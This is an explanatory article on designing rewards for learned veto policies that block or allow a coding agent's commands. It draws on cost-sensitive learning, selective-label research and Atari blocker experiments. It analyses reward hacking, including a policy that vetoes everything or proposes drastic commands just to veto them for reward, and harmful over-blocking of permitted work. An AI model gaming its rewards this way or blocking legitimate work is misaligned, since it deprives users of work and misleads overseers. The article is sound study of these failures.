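# Reward design for a learned veto policy

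## What a veto policy is and how its rewards set the point at which it blocks

A veto policy is a learned rule that decides whether to block or allow each action proposed by an AI system, called the acting agent. The two are usually separate models, but one model can fill both roles when it considers an action and then decides not to take it.

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by proposing shell commands, which are typed instructions that the computer runs directly. Some of its commands are trivial, such as `ls`, which lists files. The command `rm -rf build` deletes a folder and everything in it, which is routine if the folder holds only compiled files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of something. The command `git push --force` overwrites the project's shared history and may erase a colleague's work. The veto policy for this agent receives each command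 before it runs, along with the user's request and the record of the session so far, and returns either "veto" or "allow".

Several recent systems put a check in this position. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), hand-written checks intercept each tool call, which is a request by the agent to run a program or an outside service. The checks pass the call, block it or return feedback that the agent can use to try again. When the retries run out, the block becomes permanent and a human receives an alert. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a language model with written instructions to check agents that operate a computer through its interface. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a proposed call from 0 to 1 by how far a sequence of later calls could undo it, and vetoes any state-changing call that scores below 0.80.

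None of these checks learns from rewards. Someone set the 0.80 threshold by hand, and anyone who finds it too strict can change it. A learned veto policy also has a point at which it starts to block, but nobody sets it directly. The designer chooses the rewards, and training pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most, so the rewards determine where that point falls.

### Rewards, returns and errors

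In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number the policy receives after each action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a session. Most methods discount later rewards and use the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29, and if γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

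A written reward is a stand-in for what its author wants, and a policy can earn high reward while failing at what the reward was for. This is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a written reward unhackable if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected return under the true reward. This condition is very demanding because, across all probabilistic policies, a pair of reward functions meets it only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict test, under which reward hacking occurs when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than some base policy. For a coding agent, a sensible base policy would be the same agent running without a veto.

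A veto policy can err by vetoing a safe command (a false positive) or by allowing a harmful one (a false negative, or missed harm). Many false positives together amount to over-blocking. *StepGuard* (2026) breaks down both kinds of error for a model that checks tool calls. Of its 307 false positives, 43.6% were benign uses of sensitive tools, which for a coding agent would mean blocking `rm` regardless of what it deletes. The 268 false negatives had no dominant cause; the largest group, missed malicious intent, made up 19.8%. However, a veto during an innocent task is not always a false positive. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under conversational attack, notes that the blocked call may itself lack authorisation, or may be acceptable only once the user has confirmed it.

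### The reward table and the veto threshold

A single decision has four possible outcomes, so a designer has four rewards to choose:

| | The command is harmful | The command is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | a | c |
| Allow | b | d |

The policy does not know which column it is in. Suppose it puts the probability of harm at p. The expected rewards are then:

- for vetoing, p·a + (1 − p)·c
- for allowing, p·b + (1 − p)·d

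Subtract the allowing line from the vetoing line, and write h for a − b and s for d − c. So h is the reward for vetoing a harmful command minus the reward for executing it, and s is the reward for executing a safe command minus the reward for vetoing it. What remains is p·h − (1 − p)·s. If h and s are both positive, this is above zero exactly when

p > s / (s + h)

The right-hand side is the veto threshold, the probability of harm above which blocking earns more than allowing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same formula for classifiers, with costs in place of rewards.

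Here are two tables that differ in one entry:

| | Even table | Heavy penalty for missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Veto a harmful command | +1 | +1 |
| Allow a harmful command | −1 | −10 |
| Allow a safe command | +1 | +1 |
| Veto a safe command | −1 | −1 |
| h | 2 | 11 |
| s | 2 | 2 |
| Veto threshold | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/13 ≈ 0.15 |

Suppose the coding agent proposes `git push --force` and the policy puts the probability of harm at 0.2. Under the even table, a veto earns −0.6 on average and letting the command run earns +0.6, so the command runs. Under the heavy penalty, a veto still earns −0.6, but allowing the command now earns 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the policy blocks it. Four out of five such vetoes will stop a safe command. The policy is still following its rewards, because the −10 for a missed harm outweighs the penalties for four wrong blocks. The designer may not have intended that many wrong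 blocks, and the −10 alone doesn't make the number obvious.

The formula needs both differences to be positive. Elkan calls this condition the "reasonableness" of a cost matrix, meaning that a wrong decision should always have a higher cost than the right one. If s is zero or negative while h is positive, vetoing earns at least as much reward as allowing, even when the command is certainly safe. The best policy is then to veto every command. A rule that rewards only vetoes and penalises execution can produce this result.

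### Only two differences matter

Different reward tables can produce the same decisions, because the point at which the policy blocks depends only on the ratio of h to s. Adding a constant to both entries in a column changes neither h nor s, and multiplying the whole table by a positive number doesn't change their ratio. The heavy-penalty table therefore leads to exactly the same decisions as one that gives 0 for any veto, +2 for running a safe command and −11 for running a harmful one. The second table arguably represents the outcomes more accurately, because a vetoed command changes nothing on the machine, whether or not it would have done damage.

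Elkan criticizes the published cost matrix for a well-known set of bank loan data. The matrix assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to turning away a good one, and zero to either correct decision. But turning someone away leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whatever the customer would have done, so the two "deny" entries should be equal. The error arose because the matrix measured a forgone profit from one baseline and a real loss from another. Elkan advises measuring all gains and losses from a single baseline, the state of affairs before the decision.

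The entries can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if not. For a $50 payment, s is 21 and h is 70, which puts the threshold at about 0.23. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 0.04. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, also gives every scenario its own penalties for missing a real emergency and for taking an unwarranted action.

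Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply this to tool-using agents. A read-only search and an irreversible transfer may each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but only the search is easy to redo, so they multiply the probability of failure by the size of the consequence. In their simulation, 14.75% of task runs ended with a harmful side effect when a gate ranked actions by uncertainty alone, compared with 7.02% for their method using the same amount of compute. Ranking by the simple product of probability and consequence reduced harm slightly further, to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a human for approval instead of 8.7%. They assumed the effectiveness of each intervention rather than measuring it, so the figures compare allocation rules but are weak evidence of how any of them would perform in deployment.

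### How training reaches the threshold, or misses it

Several of the systems that learn from such tables use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the reward rule scores each one. Training subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO with 16 answers per question and hand-written rewards for correct answers and correct format. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking.

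That division by the standard deviation cancels the distance between rewards whenever a group contains only two distinct values. Suppose a command is harmful, and in a group of four answers three veto it and one allows it. Under the even table the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the normalised scores are +0.58 for each veto and −1.73 for the answer that allows the command. Replacing −1 with −10 gives exactly the same normalised scores. If the table is the only source of reward and each training command has one fixed label, the tenfold penalty has no effect, and training pushes the policy towards a threshold of 0.5.

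A designer who wants a threshold of 0.15 can leave out the division or change the mix of training examples. Elkan worked out the proportions for ordinary classifiers. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 2/13, or about 0.15, means keeping all the harmful examples and 2 of every 11 safe ones. The same proportion works here because it makes each harmful command count 5.5 times as much as a safe one.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that learned models behave roughly as if they had a threshold. When Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, could decline to answer a question, its confidence predicted whether it would, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was 38.6%. The switch was gradual, spread over roughly nine percentage points on either side. Telling the model to use a particular threshold changed its behaviour,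 but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. These results concern decisions about answering questions, and models may behave differently when blocking another system's commands.

### Chow's rule

Pattern recognition researchers have long studied this threshold, originally for machines that read printed characters and may decline to read a smudged one. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) chose the decisions that minimise expected risk, given weights assigned in advance to the consequences. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

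In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule in its modern form. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for declining, where c is between 0 and 0.5. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

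A reward table can give 0 for running a safe command, −1 for running a harmful one and −c for any veto. Vetoing a harmful command then gains h = 1 − c, and vetoing a safe one loses s = c, so the threshold s/(s + h) is c. With c at 0.2, the policy vetoes any command with more than a 20% chance of harm.

Chow's classifier is not an exact match for a veto policy, because it has three options instead of two. It can call a command safe, call it harmful, or decline to judge. With c at 0.2, it would allow commands with a probability of harm below 0.2, veto those above 0.8, and pass the rest to someone else, typically a person. Some systems have this third option, including a variant of *POLAR* that asks the user to confirm. Without it, the veto has to be used both for commands that seem harmful and for those that are hard to judge.

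*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) revives the idea for factual questions. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. This reverses the derivation by starting from the desired threshold and solving for the reward. The designer of a veto policy could do the same, which seems better than picking a reward of −10 because it looks severe.

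### Two assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumed that the policy's probability estimate, p, is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The policy needs slightly less than that, because it only has to place each command on the correct side of the threshold, but current models often fall short even so. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that judge whether text is safe. The study measured calibration error by grouping predictions by stated confidence, comparing that confidence with the share that proved correct, and averaging the gaps. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on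 model responses, and anything above 10% usually counts as poor.

Most predictions from several of those models carried a confidence above 90%. If nearly every probability of harm that a veto policy uses is below 0.1 or above 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 changes almost no decisions, however carefully the designer chose the table. Liu and colleagues studied chat moderation with models that are now old, but the problem remains. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among the strongest classifiers it tested, gave less reliable confidence estimates. One partial remedy is to find the working threshold by experiment, as Elkan suggests for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities.

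The formula also treats each decision as independent, but a coding agent's commands affect one another. A script may be harmless to download but harmful to run, and a vetoed agent usually tries something else. In *OSGuard*, the agent revises its proposal after each block, and the episode fails if the checker approves nothing within a fixed number of attempts. How much harm a block does therefore depends on what the agent does next. *TACT-Bench* compared a checker that blocked 7.1% of the calls it examined with a stricter one that blocked 32.2%. Among episodes where the less strict checker blocked something, 91.7% still ended in the correct safe state. The stricter checker permanently withheld an authorised call in 101 benign episodes, and 100 of those failed.

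If the derivation uses discounted returns instead of immediate rewards, the algebra stays the same, but h and s then include everything that follows a veto or an execution. The designer would no longer set their values directly, and they would change with the acting agent. Kang and colleagues tested their 0.80 gate on six agents in simulated customer service. On airline tasks, it raised the average task score of the four weaker agents by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered that of the two stronger ones by 0.07 and 0.12. Across all three task domains, it raised the score in eight of the eighteen combinations of agent and domain. Task score does not measure prevented harm, so the gate may have been worthwhile even where the score fell.

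## What goes wrong with paying for vetoes and penalising execution

A designer who mainly wants to avoid expensive mistakes might train a veto policy with a reward of +1 for vetoing a high-cost action, −1 for executing one, and 0 for either vetoing or executing a safe action. This reward gives the policy no reason to let any action through.

### The bare rule

| | The command is high-cost | The command is safe |
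|---|---|---|
| Veto | +1 | 0 |
| Allow | −1 | 0 |

Here h is 2 and s is 0, so the veto threshold is 0. Vetoing a command earns more than allowing it if there is any chance that the command is high-cost, and the same if there is none. Vetoing every command therefore never earns less than judging each one carefully.

Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 50 are high-cost. A policy that vetoes only those 50 scores 50, the highest possible score. A policy that vetoes all 1,000 also scores 50, but the agent gets no work done. Someone watching the reward during training couldn't tell the two policies apart. The policy also has no incentive to find out more about a command, because checking what is in the folder before ruling on `rm -rf build` cannot raise its score above that of one that vetoes everything without checking.

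Training won't always produce a blanket veto. Under GRPO, all the answers about a safe command score 0, so that command doesn't push the policy towards or away from vetoing. But vetoing `rm` on a valuable folder earns a reward, and the policy can learn to veto `rm` on a disposable folder too, because wrong vetoes aren't penalised. The calculation shows only that the rule would never correct this habit. How far the habit spreads depends on the model and its training examples.

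If the rule penalises every execution, perhaps to save computing time, vetoing every command becomes the strictly best policy. With a penalty of 1 for running a safe command, the careful policy scores 50 − 950 = −900, while the blanket veto still scores 50. Even a penalty of 0.01 makes vetoing a certainly safe command better than running it. Agents that act, rather than veto, can similarly stop acting when trained with penalties alone.

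The obvious fix is to reward each safe execution. Adding a reward of 0.1 to the bare rule moves the threshold from 0 to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and a reward of 2 moves it to 0.5.

### High cost is not the same as harm

The label "high-cost" creates a separate problem because it describes what an action uses up, while harm also depends on what the user gets in return. Suppose the coding agent wants to rent $200 of computing time to repair a damaged customer database, and the repair is worth $5,000 to the user. If the rule counts anything above $100 as high-cost, this command certainly qualifies. Any table that rewards vetoing high-cost commands over executing them will then favour a veto, whatever its probability threshold. A more accurate cost estimate would only make the policy block the repair more reliably.

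The label can also miss harm from actions that take almost no computing time, such as uploading a file of passwords to a public website or running `git push --force`. A designer can fix this by counting damage as well as computing time, but that still leaves out the benefit of the action.

A better label would compare the outcome of running the command with the outcome of not running it, following Elkan's advice to use a single baseline. The database repair then counts as a gain of $4,800. This difference is harder to measure than cost, because the price of an action is often known beforehand, while its value may appear only days later. The user may also want to be asked before the agent spends $200, even when the expense is worthwhile. Still, a policy trained on cost alone can score steadily better under the written rule while making the agent less useful, which is reward hacking even if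 every cost estimate is correct.

### When vetoes keep the rewards coming

Suppose the designer has dealt with both problems. The high-cost commands really are harmful, and the table rewards safe work and penalises wrong vetoes:

| | The command is high-cost | The command is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | +1 | −0.5 |
| Allow | −1 | +1 |

This reward table is sensible for a single decision. The veto threshold is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and a policy that can distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones gets the most reward by allowing the safe ones.

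Now suppose the agent keeps proposing commands until one runs, which ends the episode. Each proposal is high-cost or safe with equal probability, the policy can tell which it is, and the discount factor is 0.95. Let V be the expected discounted return from the start of an episode.

A careful policy vetoes high-cost proposals and allows the first safe one. Half the time it earns 1 and faces another proposal, and half the time it earns 1 and the episode ends:

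V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.95V) + 0.5 × 1, so V = 1/0.525 ≈ 1.9

A blanket veto earns 1 or −0.5 with equal probability, an average of 0.25, and always faces another proposal:

V = 0.25 + 0.95V, so V = 0.25/0.05 = 5

The blanket veto earns more than twice as much as careful judging, even though the policy correctly predicts that half of its vetoes are wrong. Allowing a safe command earns 1 but stops further high-cost proposals, each of which would earn 1 when vetoed. Even a single wrong veto followed by careful judging earns −0.5 + 0.95 × 1.9, or about 1.3, compared with 1 for allowing the command.

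If vetoing a high-cost command earns 0 instead of a bonus, careful judging earns about 0.95 and vetoing every command earns −5. The policy can then earn a positive reward only once per episode, by letting a safe command run, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The veto bonus isn't needed to set the threshold. Subtracting 1 from both entries in the high-cost column makes the reward 0 for a veto and −2 for an execution. The one-step threshold stays at 0.43, but over the episode careful judging now beats the blanket veto by the same score of 0.95 to −5. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the best choice in a single decision, but it matters over an episode because the policy's choices affect how many high-cost proposals it sees.

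Other repairs are less dependable:

- **A larger penalty for wrong vetoes.** Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the value of a blanket veto to 0, which solves the problem when half the proposals are high-cost. If 70% are high-cost, the blanket veto is worth 8 and careful judging about 3. The penalty that works depends on the acting agent, and may stop working when someone replaces that agent.
- **A lower discount.** At 0.8, careful judging is worth 1.67 and a blanket veto 1.25. The order reverses once the discount rises above about 0.86, so a table can pass a test with short-sighted training and fail later.
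- **A limit on proposals.** If the episode ends after five proposals with no further penalty, the best policy vetoes the first two whatever they are, then judges the remaining three correctly.

A charge for each veto is another option, but it has to be large enough to offset what the bonus brings in.

The example makes the strong assumption that any execution ends the episode. In most coding sessions, the agent runs many commands. If proposals arrive at the same rate and in the same mix whatever the policy decides, future rewards are the same after a veto as after an execution, and the one-step table works as intended. The failure occurs only if vetoes lead to more proposals that earn a reward than executions do. This could happen in an ordinary session if a blocked agent retries with variants of the same bad command, because the policy would get a bonus for vetoing each attempt.

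### Shaping rewards and why a veto bonus isn't one

The episode example is a calculation, but trained agents have exploited repeatable bonuses in other tasks. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot soccer player that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The player "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly without trying to score.

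Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a class of bonuses that avoids this problem, and their proof is the subject of a lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a shaping reward whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the rider gets closer to the goal. The rider then gets a bonus for moving towards the goal and a penalty for moving away. Without discounting, these bonuses and penalties sum to zero over a full circle.

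In the discounted sum of shaping rewards over an episode, the potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and the policy's choices cannot affect it. Klassen gives the equivalent proof for individual decisions, showing that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

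A bonus for vetoes doesn't have this form. First suppose that the episode example has a flat bonus of +1 for every veto, and that each state in which a command awaits a decision has the same potential Φ. A veto leads from one such state to another, so its shaping reward is 0.95Φ − Φ = −0.05Φ, which equals +1 only if Φ is −20. An execution ends the episode, where the potential is zero, so its shaping reward is 0 − (−20) = +20. A shaping reward of this form that gives 1 for each veto must therefore also give 20 for each execution. That is the discounted value of vetoing forever at 1 per veto, so the policy gains nothing by keeping the episode open.

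The example gives a bonus only for vetoes of high-cost commands, and no potential function can reproduce that bonus. It is +1 whether the next command is high-cost or safe, so both kinds of state would need a potential of −20. Vetoing a safe command would then also earn +1, but the actual rule gives no bonus for it.

A bonus outside this class can still be harmless in a particular setting, as the example with a discount of 0.8 shows, but the designer has to check each case because the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is bad. If potential-based shaping were added to the bare rule, a blanket veto would still score as well as careful judging.

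Shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of how much reward each action will bring. For a veto policy, a plausible potential would be an estimate of how much of the user's task is complete. Letting a useful command run would raise the estimate, letting a destructive one run would lower it, and a veto that left the project unchanged would earn little or no shaping reward.

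### A veto that cancels reward but earns none

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about rewarding caution. Image models were trained partly on a learned reward that predicts which pictures people prefer, and they learned to raise this reward in ways that made some pictures worse. Ban, Hsu and colleagues identified two recurring exploits from 205 failures: adding garbled text that nobody had requested, and drifting towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style.

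They built detectors for both exploits and compared two ways of using them. The first added a reward for passing the detectors. The second was a one-sided veto, which cancels the preference reward when a detector finds an exploit, but only if that reward is positive. If z is the preference reward after normalisation, and v is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the model receives

z − v · max(z, 0)

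If a picture contains an exploit, a z of 1.2 is reduced to 0, while a z of −0.7 stays at −0.7. A picture without an exploit keeps its z, with no bonus for avoiding one. Under the additive rule, by contrast, a dull picture can earn reward because it contains no garbled text.

The results below are win rates against the original FLUX.2 model, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The columns are for two preference rewards, the existing public reward PickScore and one that Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million human votes.

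| Use of the detectors | Their own preference reward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Passing them adds reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| No detectors | 0.642 | 0.581 |

The one-sided veto clearly beat the additive reward, also with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but it scored no better than training without detectors. This suggests that rewarding compliance did harm, and is little evidence that the veto improved the pictures overall. Ban and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so differences as small as 0.01 mean little.

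They also tested a veto that applies too widely. Photorealism is a fault in a picture that should look like a cartoon, but not when the user asked for a photograph. With their own preference reward, applying the detectors to every prompt lowered the win rate from 0.635 to 0.559. With PickScore, it made almost no difference.

This veto acts on reward during training and never blocks an agent's action, so the result applies to a veto policy only by analogy. The analogous reward table gives 0 for any veto, a positive reward for running a safe command and a negative reward for running a harmful one. The policy can then avoid losses by vetoing, but it earns no reward for doing so. The same change made careful judging the best policy in the episode example.

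"Earns nothing" refers to the reward before the final comparison between pictures. The training method, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward, so a good picture without an exploit still gains when others in its group lose their reward.

### Blocked commands never show their true cost

All of these tables assume that someone can tell whether a command was harmful. That may be true if people have labelled the training commands in advance, but it often isn't when a veto policy learns from its own decisions in use. If the policy allows `rm -rf build` and the folder held the only copy of something, the user will probably notice. If the policy vetoes the command, nobody learns whether deleting the folder would have mattered.

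Researchers have studied this situation as "apple tasting", which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992 and 2000. A learner in a packing plant judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses the formal version, in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a veto policy, predicting 1 means allowing the command.

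Researchers in a related literature call this problem "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives three examples: a bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, a court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it grants bail, and an employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them. The missing outcomes affect evaluation as well as learning. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it would replace. The logs available for judging a new veto policy would contain no outcomes for the commands the old policy blocked.

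#### Wrong vetoes last longer than wrong approvals

Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe false rejections as self-fulfilling and false acceptances as self-correcting. A bank that lends to the wrong kind of customer will see defaults and can revise its model, but a bank that wrongly rejects a kind of customer gets no data that would reveal the mistake. The paper's reward is +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for an unpaid one and 0 for any rejection, so a sensible reward table with no bonus for rejecting doesn't prevent this problem.

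Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that such a learner may never recover. In their setting, one case in ten is of a kind that shares no features with the others, and its true value is slightly above the cutoff for acceptance. The learner starts with some random examples and then updates only on cases it accepts. Because the initial examples are noisy, there is a fixed chance that its estimate for the unusual kind falls below the cutoff. If it does, the learner rejects every later case of that kind, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For a coding agent, the unusual kind might be database migrations. The theorem covers cases close to the cutoff, so each mistake is small.

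*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Every case is good, and 90% have the feature value −1 while 10% have the value +1. The model has a single parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and accepts a case when θ times the feature is at least zero. Training on complete data would give θ = 0, which accepts every case. If θ starts anywhere above zero, the model accepts only the 10% with the value +1. Those cases are all good, so retraining moves θ to B. The model is then as confident as it can be in a rule that rejects 90% of the good cases. B can be any size, so the error has no fixed limit. The model is deliberately crude, and a richer one might avoid this failure, but the example needs no noise and no change in the population.

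#### How a veto policy could exploit the gap

The missing outcomes matter more when an estimate of damage also determines the reward. Suppose a second model estimates how much damage each command would do, and the veto policy gets +1 for vetoing any command with a high estimate. If an estimate is too low, the command runs and the damage reveals the error, but if it is too high, the policy blocks the command and no outcome contradicts the estimate. The uncorrected errors are therefore mostly overestimates, which reward wrong vetoes.

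The incentive is worse if one model both proposes actions and decides whether to block them. It could propose a drastic command just to veto it, collect +1 and repeat, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles. Both predictions follow from the reward rule. Research on apple tasting and selective labels supports the claim that wrong rejections can persist, but it doesn't show a trained veto policy exploiting them.

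#### Evidence from payment fraud

Systems that block payments have the same gap in their records. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month trial of a check called Daredevil, which an app used on 12,474 suspicious transactions. Daredevil passed 7,612, and only 12 of those led to chargebacks, where a bank reverses a disputed payment. So 0.16% of the passed transactions turned out to be fraudulent, which the study calls the false negative rate. The actual false negative rate is the share of all fraud that Daredevil missed, which also depends on how many of the 4,862 blocked transactions were fraudulent. The study couldn't give a false positive rate for the trial because the app didn't share that data. *PixSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of instant-payment fraud, reports finding no figure for the value of fraud prevented before settlement in either a banking survey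 or an archive of central bank documents.

Estimates of the cost of wrong blocks need careful reading. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites a 2015 industry estimate of $118 billion in wrongly blocked card sales, compared with $9 billion in actual card fraud. The first figure is the value of sales and the second is a loss, so they aren't directly comparable. The paper assumes that half of blocked sales go through on a second attempt and that the card issuer earns 1.75% of each sale. On those assumptions, $118 billion in blocked sales costs issuers only about $1 billion. A reward based on the issuer's losses would ignore the harm to merchants and customers.

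#### Getting the missing outcomes back

The original remedy for apple tasting was to accept at random some cases the model would reject, with a probability that falls over time. Jiang and colleagues note that a later study of email spam found this less effective than a simple greedy strategy. Pacchiano and colleagues' method is more selective. It temporarily adds a rejected case to the data with a favourable label, retrains the model and accepts the case if the retrained model would accept it. Among the rejected cases it reconsidered, it was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes that this kind of optimism still increases false acceptances.

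Valdrighi and colleagues place upper and lower bounds on the probability that each rejected case is good, and train against a pessimistic loss based on those bounds, which avoids experimenting on rejected cases. This keeps each update within a limited distance of the update that complete data would give, and the distance shrinks as the bounds tighten. But bounds tighter than 0 and 1 require some knowledge about the rejected command.

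*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) lists two direct ways to measure an existing payment fraud system: letting a control group through, and sending a sample of transactions for manual review. Tocker calls manual fraud labels extremely noisy and proposes a statistical estimate instead.

A veto policy for a coding agent could use either direct method, but a control group is risky when commands are irreversible. A bank that makes a bad loan as an experiment loses a known sum, while an experimental `rm -rf` may destroy irreplaceable work. Running a sample of vetoed commands on a disposable copy of the project would reveal many of the missing outcomes at little risk. This would work less well for commands that send messages, move money or change a system outside the copy. A human reviewer may be the only source of labels for those commands.

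## A blocker trained from human interventions in Atari games

A veto policy can also learn without reward, by imitating a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched an agent play and blocked its catastrophic actions. A classifier called the blocker learned to reproduce those decisions and then took over. The blocker received no reward for a veto, so it had none of the incentives to over-block that a veto bonus creates. Only the acting agent was trained by reward, and it received a penalty each time the person or the blocker stopped one of its actions.

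The agents in the 2017 experiments were small networks that each learned a single game from scratch, so their scores don't indicate how well a current model would check a coding agent's commands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats blocking unsafe actions as a standard safety technique. The experiments remain useful because they compared blocking with using a penalty alone.

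### The earlier protocol

Two of the researchers had already worked on a simpler version. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe an agent on a grid where reaching the goal earns +1, falling into lava earns −200 and every other square earns 0. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a person blocks the move. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It gets no sign that anyone intervened, so both appear to be ordinary results of the move.

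The program stores each blocked combination of square and move, and the person can leave once the list is complete. That can't work in a game with too many possible screens to list, so Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions for such games.

They also worked out how a person with imperfect knowledge could avoid blocking the best action. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's long-run value is wrong by at most β, and the person blocks only actions whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. The best action is always allowed, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. Any other allowed action is worth at most 4β less than the best. If β is 5 points, for example, the person blocks actions that seem more than 10 points worse than the top choice, and an allowed action could be worth up to 20 points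 less than the best.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified Pong, and counted exceeding a speed limit as a catastrophe. A program did the blocking instead of a person. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was penalized but not blocked performed almost as well as the blocked agent, but its total return over that period was about five times worse.

### From a person's decisions to a cut-off

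In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one of the researchers watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. The software recorded each screen, the proposed action and the researcher's decision.

The blocker was a small image network trained on these records with a standard classification loss, which doesn't treat a missed catastrophe as worse than a wrong block. The researchers made the blocker cautious after training by setting a cut-off on its output by hand. A very low cut-off misses almost no catastrophes but blocks many safe actions, so they started low and raised it until the agent could learn the game. The blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

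This cut-off serves the same purpose as the veto threshold in a reward table, but the designer sets it directly. The weak point is the test for when to stop raising it, which is whether the agent can still learn. An agent can learn Pong despite many wrong blocks because each one lasts a fraction of a second. A single wrong block may make a coding agent fail its whole task, so the test would be too lenient for coding agents.

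### The three games

Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
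| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

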